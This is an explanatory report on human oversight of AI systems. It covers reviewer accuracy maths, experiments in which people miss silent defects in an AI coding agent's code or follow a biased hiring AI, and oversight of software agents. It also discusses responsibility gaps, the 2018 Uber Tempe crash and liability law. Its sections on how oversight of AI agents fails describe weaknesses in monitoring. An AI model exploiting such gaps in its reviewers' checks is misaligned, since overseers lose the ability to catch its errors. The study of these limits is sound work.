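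The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After these rulings Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, though later orders may have changed this.

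The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide on the use of force. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander should not have to find out during an operation that a supplier reads the contract differently. But Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, and it is not unusual for a manufacturer to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but it went much further and labelled Anthropic a security risk.

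The Pentagon also bought from OpenAI, which announced an agreement on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI said the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so that clause alone would not rule out drones that hunt for tanks. OpenAI also relied on other protections, such as keeping its models in the cloud and off the weapons, and said the contract locked in the relevant policies as they stood at the time.

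Under the AI Act, a supermarket chain must follow the developer's instructions for a high-risk system. The Pentagon has no comparable legal duty, so a developer's conditions apply only as long as the department agrees to them. NSPM-11 has since weakened developers' position further. According to Small Wars Journal, it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and officials must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy.

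A limit set by statute would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026, but their passage through Congress was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and would leave more detail to the department than the Senate version.

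## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A human reviewer can add errors as well as remove them, because she may overrule the software when it is right. Suppose the parcel company's software recommends 10,000 dismissals in a year, 500 of them wrong, and a manager checks every one. She catches 40% of the wrong recommendations, which saves 200 drivers' jobs, but she also overrules 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 285 errors. The company ends the year with 585 errors instead of 500. If the software had made 2,000 errors, the manager, at the same rates, would have reduced them to 1,440.

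| | Software makes 500 errors | Software makes 2,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager misses | 300 | 1,200 |
| Correct recommendations she overrules | 285 | 240 |
| Errors after her review | 585 | 1,440 |

Suppose a system errs at rate e, and a reviewer catches a share h of the errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The review removes eh from the error rate and adds (1 − e)f, so the final error rate is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f. The review therefore helps only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. This ratio must exceed 19 if the software errs 5% of the time, but only 4 if it errs 20% of the time. The manager's h/f is about 13, so her review reduces errors only if the software errs more than about 7% of the time. A reviewer who was useful when the company bought the software could start adding more errors than she removes after the developer improves it, even if she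 works as carefully as before.

The calculation assumes that every error she catches gets corrected and that all errors do equal harm. But her boss might reject her objections, and wrongly firing a driver probably does more harm than keeping one who should have been fired. If a wrongful dismissal counts as twice as harmful, her review reduces the harm at the 5% error rate from 1,000 units to 885. The calculation also holds h and f fixed, although people may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

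Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to trust the good outputs, and the two together must do better than either alone. At the 5% error rate, the manager detects errors but doesn't achieve synergy, because the software makes fewer mistakes without her.

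### Recent experiments

The newest experiment measured h directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself) to write the code. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail. In the rest, it contained a silent defect, which passed the check. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%.

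In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed the defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often the wrong one. For example, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases people did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five others they ran a test that exposed the defect but did not recognise what the result meant.

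Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. A manager's sincere assurance that she checks every file is therefore weak evidence that she finds the mistakes.

The 39% figure should not be applied to other jobs. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so it depended heavily on which defects the researchers had planted. Two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, a far higher share than most reviewers would see at work. Whether a review reduces errors depends not only on h but also on how often reviewers introduce errors into correct work.

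*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment on discrimination. The study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game about repaying a loan, then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version left both out. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair version and 477 with the generic one.

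The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

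Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But across thousands of choices, this weak influence reversed the direction of the gender bias, a change that no single reviewer would have noticed.

An important limit of the study is that the researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. An employer that punishes discrimination might get better results. However, participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so the incentive may be fairly realistic.

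### Green's critique and the 2024 meta-analysis

These results are consistent with earlier research. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some required human discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what any of these policies required, and that the policies therefore gave a false sense of security about faulty algorithms.

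The policies on "meaningful" oversight did not define the term, but they generally called for reviewers who could override the system, understood it and did not depend on it. Green found problems with all three. People who can override algorithms often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in an output even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify outputs. In one of his examples, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

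In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most critical decisions do, this gap was 0.27.

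The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at each task. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they spoiled some of its correct answers. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, reviewers needed the same ratio of h to f to improve on it, and they reached it only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

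The meta-analysis does not show that companies should remove human reviewers. Where the law forbids full automation, the relevant comparison may be with a person working alone, and the AI helped in that comparison. Most of the experiments also took place under artificial conditions, and their results varied enormously. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so an ordinary reviewer probably now reduces accuracy in more decisions than before.

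### Judges and child-welfare workers

Reviewers in real institutions often reject an algorithm's advice. US judges have used risk scores for years when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on six pretrial tools in which the standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges frequently override the tools, and the scores have had at most modest effects on their decisions.

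A randomised trial gave similar results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that giving judges the scores made little overall difference to their decisions or to what the arrested people did afterwards.

Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a Kentucky tool meant to get more people released before trial did not increase releases overall and widened racial gaps, because judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The paper's findings from Virginia are more mixed. Judges there gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, but they also refused to give young defendants the longer sentences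 that following the tool would have produced. Youth raised the tool's estimate of future crime, but the judges apparently treated it as a reason for mercy. They were making a judgment about the purpose of a sentence more than correcting a prediction, and the ability to do this is one reason to have a judge.

Green thinks that judges' overrides usually do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say there is limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Their more cautious view seems right. If a judge detains someone whom the tool considered safe, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime, so researchers cannot directly count how many of the judge's overrides were mistakes. The judge may also have seen something in court that the tool did not record.

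The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. It later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, partly by recording zeros where families had a history, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

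Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, but they had heard the call and could look at the family's records themselves, so they had information they could use to contradict the score. The parcel company's manager would be in a similar position if she saw the scanner's repair history. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about how people respond to large errors.

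Other research on the same tool supports the finding. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes work showing that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool, even though they had very little information about how it worked. Knowing the case may therefore matter more to a reviewer than knowing how the software works.

### Why reviewers miss errors

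Automation bias, which researchers have studied in pilots and other groups, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a manager makes an error of commission if she approves a system's mistaken recommendation to dismiss a driver even though the driver's file mentions a broken scanner.

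Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice after seeing a system make mistakes. This raises f, whereas automation bias lowers h. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly involve tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while studies of aversion mostly involve predicting what people will do. That may be why police officers trusted facial recognition too much while judges often set risk scores aside.

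Selective agreement means accepting advice when it matches what one already believes. This is a serious problem for oversight because it lets a prejudiced reviewer present her own preference as the software's finding. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier studies that found selective agreement, and they draw a similar conclusion from their own. But their measurements support that conclusion only weakly, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with it.

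Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. At the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, nobody could have read a file. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that giving everyone five more minutes would have doubled their success.

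Reviewers also need to be able to do the work they are checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Relying on reviewers' skill is a problem in the long run, because people who hand over the work stop practising it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Similarly, a manager who has only approved scores may never learn to judge a driver.

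Rare errors are probably the hardest to deal with, because a reviewer who has seen the software succeed many times has good reason to expect it to succeed again. Right after seeing the coding agent fail visibly, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. Participants who saw the agent complete one task correctly in between fixed 1 of 11. That second group had six people, so the result only hints that alertness fades quickly.

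Even if a reviewer stayed alert, when AI errors are rare she would have to make very few mistakes of her own to correct more errors than she added. If only 50 of the 10,000 dismissals were wrong and the manager caught 20 of them, she would reduce the total number of errors only by wrongly overruling fewer than 20 of the 9,950 correct ones, or about one in 500, and few people are that consistent. As systems improve, the case for having someone review every decision therefore depends more on other reasons, such as giving the driver a hearing.

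### What helps, and how good the evidence is

Lawmakers often try to help reviewers by requiring explanations, but the evidence that this works is poor. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display showing a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

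Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the output is more promising, because a score can change what they pay attention to. In simulated court cases that Green describes, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. If the manager first wrote down whether she would dismiss the driver, the score could not influence that answer, and she could use any disagreement to decide which files to reread. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which prompting people to think before or while they received AI advice reduced over-reliance.

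Reviewers' independent judgment has to be about the particular case. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment stated their general preferences before they saw any advice, and the discriminatory AI still influenced them. Judging each case independently also takes most of the time that the software was meant to save. A company could save time by requiring independent judgment for only a random sample of decisions.

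Seeded errors, such as the 50 strong applications hidden among those a recruitment tool had marked down, measure h and make errors less rare. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. One said the result had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because every participant got the feedback and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

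The value of a seeded test also depends on which errors are planted. A company would record a success rate of 75% if it planted mistakes like the easiest in that experiment, and 8% if it planted mistakes like the hardest. The parcel company should plant faults like the broken scanner, which leave the score looking normal, and it must remove them before anyone gets a dismissal letter.

Common sense strongly supports limiting reviewers' workload, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. But these workshops examined how the work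 felt and did not establish how many cases a person can review well.

A deployer also cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from the software's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system but 29.6% from the other, so the second would need about a quarter less reviewer time.

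Reviewers need the authority to reject an AI's recommendation, but that authority does not make them accurate. Faas and colleagues adopt a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. US judges have as much power to refuse as anyone, yet their overrides widened racial gaps. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, but they used their more limited power well. The professionals in the hiring and lending study wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide both the guidance and the feedback. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias, though holding reviewers answerable is fair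 only if they have the time and information to do better.

Reviewers who look at one case at a time cannot see some errors. A recruiter's choice of a man over a similarly qualified woman may be defensible, and only a count over hundreds of choices will show whether the recruiter or the software consistently prefers men. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring outcomes regularly. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, adds that decision-makers should get data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test either measure, but the researchers found the discrimination by analysing the choices together, which is good evidence that an employer could do the same.

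Under Green's proposal, an agency would not be allowed to use an algorithm in a decision unless it first showed that its oversight worked. This would stop agencies from relying on untested reviewers, but if applied strictly, it could also block a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials who now decide alone.

### When the system takes many steps

The driver's manager checks one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent handling a benefit claim might look up an address, read a tax record, calculate an entitlement and write to the applicant. If the agent makes errors in 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, about 39% of its 50-step jobs will contain at least one. In practice, errors are often connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, where an agent keeps and reuses something false, from a cascade, where one error influences several later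 events. An agent that reads last year's income by mistake may complete every later step correctly, so the reviewer sees a consistent file with the wrong answer.

Organisations have mostly limited how much agents do without human involvement. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

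Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced programmers who supervise software agents at work. Much of their oversight took place before the agent acted, when they set limits on what it could do, planned the task with it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the result. Most never made a habit of reading the agent's reasoning, and they rarely watched it work, so a law that relies on a person being ready to stop the system does not fit their practice well.

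Reviewing the agent's code afterwards was harder than checking a colleague's work. There was a lot of it, and the programmers understood it only superficially because they had not written it. Whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts too.

The reviewers coped by taking shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests miss silent defects. Many skimmed the results for anything odd. When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent, so they checked least where they were least able to notice a mistake. One programmer, who had delivered a feature in a language he had not known a month earlier, reviewed every line and judged that the code "looked legit".

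Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair to the programmers, but necessary shortcuts can still miss errors, and the interviews did not measure how many got through. Twelve of the 17 programmers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when most of the programmers were giving their agents small tasks. Longer tasks would make the final review harder and watching the agent as it works more important.

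A final review also comes too late to stop actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records or sending out a refusal. One of the programmers kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A benefits office could similarly make its agent unable to send refusal letters, even when nobody is watching.

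## When the human overseer takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an error and someone gets hurt, the reviewer is usually the easiest person to blame, because noticing the error was her job and her name is on the record. Philosophers first worried about nearly the opposite problem, that machines able to learn would leave nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, an operator who uses it as the manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle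 exploded, the manufacturer is.

Matthias argues that learning machines upset both halves of this arrangement. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways its manufacturer could not have predicted. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if its programmers made none. The operator cannot supervise it if it has information she lacks or works faster than she can follow. Matthias also thinks society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. If nobody had enough control to prevent this, blaming anyone would be unjust, and Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

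The premise about prediction is the weakest. The lift's manufacturer could have predicted that some passengers would wait far too long, and set a limit, even though it could not have predicted that particular wait. Matthias replies that statistics about how well lifts usually work do not guarantee against errors, and so do not settle who is responsible. But people are often held responsible for risks they knew only as probabilities. If the parcel company knows that 5% of its software's recommendations are wrong, it can foresee that it will fire some drivers by mistake unless somebody checks, even if it cannot foresee that one driver's scanner will break. And if the software does not change between updates, the developer can test the exact version it sells.

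People can also take on responsibility in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A drunk driver who cannot steer properly is still responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Himmelreich (2019) applies similar reasoning to commanders in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. This reasoning applies well to deployers, who decide whether to use a system and how many reviewers to hire, but less well if the developer concealed the fault from them.

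Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. Kiener's view seems closer to how companies work, but it does not make anyone easier to hold to account, because if forty people each contributed a little to a wrongful dismissal, each can blame the others.

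In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is wrong. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients might be glad of that relief. But the family of the patient who did not get the bed would still want an explanation, and somebody has to be able to give it even if nobody deserves blame.

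A small gap probably remains. A careful reviewer may miss a rare mistake even when the developer has tested the software thoroughly and the employer has given reviewers enough time. Matthias compares such cases to a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. For a fired driver, the equivalent would be compensation without blame. But a company that says nobody could have foreseen an error should have to show it, since every company in that position has an incentive to say so.

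### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people usually fill such a gap by blaming the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error.

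Her second case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how rules can produce the same result. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

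Elish does not think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had given no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

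Experiments suggest that newspapers are not the only cause of this tendency. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about short, imaginary stories in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. A juror who hears weeks of evidence about a company might judge differently, but people often form their first opinion of an accident from a story about as short as the ones in the study.

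### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last six seconds before the crash as follows.

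| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
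| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake that hard to reduce the impact.

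The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its own braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

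Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers disputed what she was looking at, saying she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

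The investigators also criticised Uber on many points. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. It knew that drivers were breaking its phone rule because it had caught 18 of them in the ten or so months to February 2018, but there was no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

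The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal fault, but its finding puts one person's lapse ahead of a company's decisions, which is easy to read as a ranking of blame.

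Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county had once joined Uber in a safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county, whose attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a March 2019 letter. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the attorney gave no further reasons. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that the same letter recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

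Vasquez is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone because she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island and broke a rule she knew. She could see the road and had working brakes. It was fair to blame her, but unfair that only she was criminally punished, as if no one else was at fault. Uber should have expected this kind of inattention, since people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. A second person in the car might have told her to put the phone away.

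There isn't much of a responsibility gap either. Perhaps nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle, but Uber's staff had decided to let it discard an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, to delay braking, and to remove the second operator from the car. The company changed all three after the crash. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

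### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" about weapons without an agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that such control has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They apply both conditions to the whole system of people and machines, and say that having a person in the loop is not enough to meet them.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, and it must still do so if the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

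Uber's software failed this condition in a similar way. The moral reason to avoid hitting people applies wherever they cross, but the software's expectations about pedestrians depended partly on whether there was a crosswalk. That is irrelevant to the moral reason, just as snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. An attentive safety driver could have made up for this, so the car and driver together might have met the condition. Uber did little to make sure its drivers were watching, even though it had trained them to look for people crossing away from crosswalks, which suggests that it knew about the danger and relied on them to handle it.

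Tracing means that someone involved in designing or using the system can properly answer for what it does. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others may justly hold them responsible. The person may have met these conditions earlier, as the drunk driver did. Vasquez's responsibility for her inattention traces back to when she started the show. By then she had completed three weeks of training and knew that her job was to watch the road.

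The rest of the crash is harder to trace to one person. The engineers knew how the software handled emergencies, the trainers knew that pedestrians crossed anywhere, and supervisors could have found out what drivers did with their phones. Apparently nobody had the job of putting these facts together and deciding whether the tests were safe enough. Uber's managers were responsible for that arrangement, so they can still be blamed, but when the car went out, nobody was in the position that the theory requires.

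The tracing condition also has a weakness. It requires at least one responsible person, so a company could try to satisfy it by training an operator, getting her signature and naming her as the one who answers for everything. A condition meant to test for control would then help create a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly guard against this by saying that a person who lacks the information, options or psychological capacity to respond is not in control. They also think designers must enable users to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty. Even so, the condition works better if investigators apply it separately to each important decision, including the decision to rely on a single safety driver.

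### What a fair oversight role requires

An overseer should answer only for what she had the authority, information and time to prevent. The parcel company's manager deserves blame if she had half an hour to review the driver's file and approved his dismissal without opening it, but not for missing the broken scanner if the repair record was in a system she could not access. If she found the fault but her boss refused the permission she needed to stop the dismissal, he is mostly responsible.

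A useful test is whether a competent person who had been doing the same job for hours, under the same conditions, would probably have caught the error. Someone fresh who knows an error is coming is not a fair comparison. Vasquez does badly on this test because she was watching, or at least playing, a television show. A driver whose mind had wandered after three uneventful hours would do much better, though Herzberg would still have died.

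Some threat of punishment probably helps prevent deliberate neglect, such as watching television, and employers may object that reviewers who expect leniency will stop paying attention. But punishment cannot give a reviewer missing data, and it does little to stop her attention from fading without her noticing. Uber later addressed fading attention more directly. It put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, and installed cameras that sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, so the driver was no longer the only protection against a failure of Uber's software.

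Overseers also have some responsibility before they start work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. By the same reasoning, a manager who knows that she cannot properly review two hundred dismissals a week should say so before she begins approving them. But it is fair to expect this only if she can refuse the work or report the problem without losing her job.

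## Legal liability of developers and deployers

A driver who lost his job because of a broken scanner may care more about who pays his lost wages than about who is to blame. The AI Act does not settle who pays him, because its fines go to the state. In much of Europe, his simplest claim is against the parcel company for unfair dismissal, and the company usually has to justify firing him. Most American workers have no such claim, because their employers can generally fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Anyone seeking money from the developer has to rely on more general law, most of which was developed for harms that are easier to see than a wrong score.

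### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The driver would have to show what a careful developer would have done, such as testing how the software handled faulty scanner data, and that this would have kept his score above the cut-off. The developer holds the test records. Even if the driver obtained them, he would probably lose in England or the United States, where courts seldom award damages in negligence for financial loss alone.

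Suppose triage software ranks a hospital patient as low-risk, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient's untreated infection leaves her permanently disabled. She can prove the injury, which is of a kind the law may compensate, but she must also show which careless decision by the developer led to the ranking. If the software is a neural network, even the developer's engineers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output.

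Under product liability law, a patient injured by triage software generally does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. This is easy when a kettle explodes, but triage software that is wrong about one patient in a hundred may be as good as any on the market, so her case alone does not prove a defect. She would need to compare the software's error rate with that of a better design, and the developer has the data.

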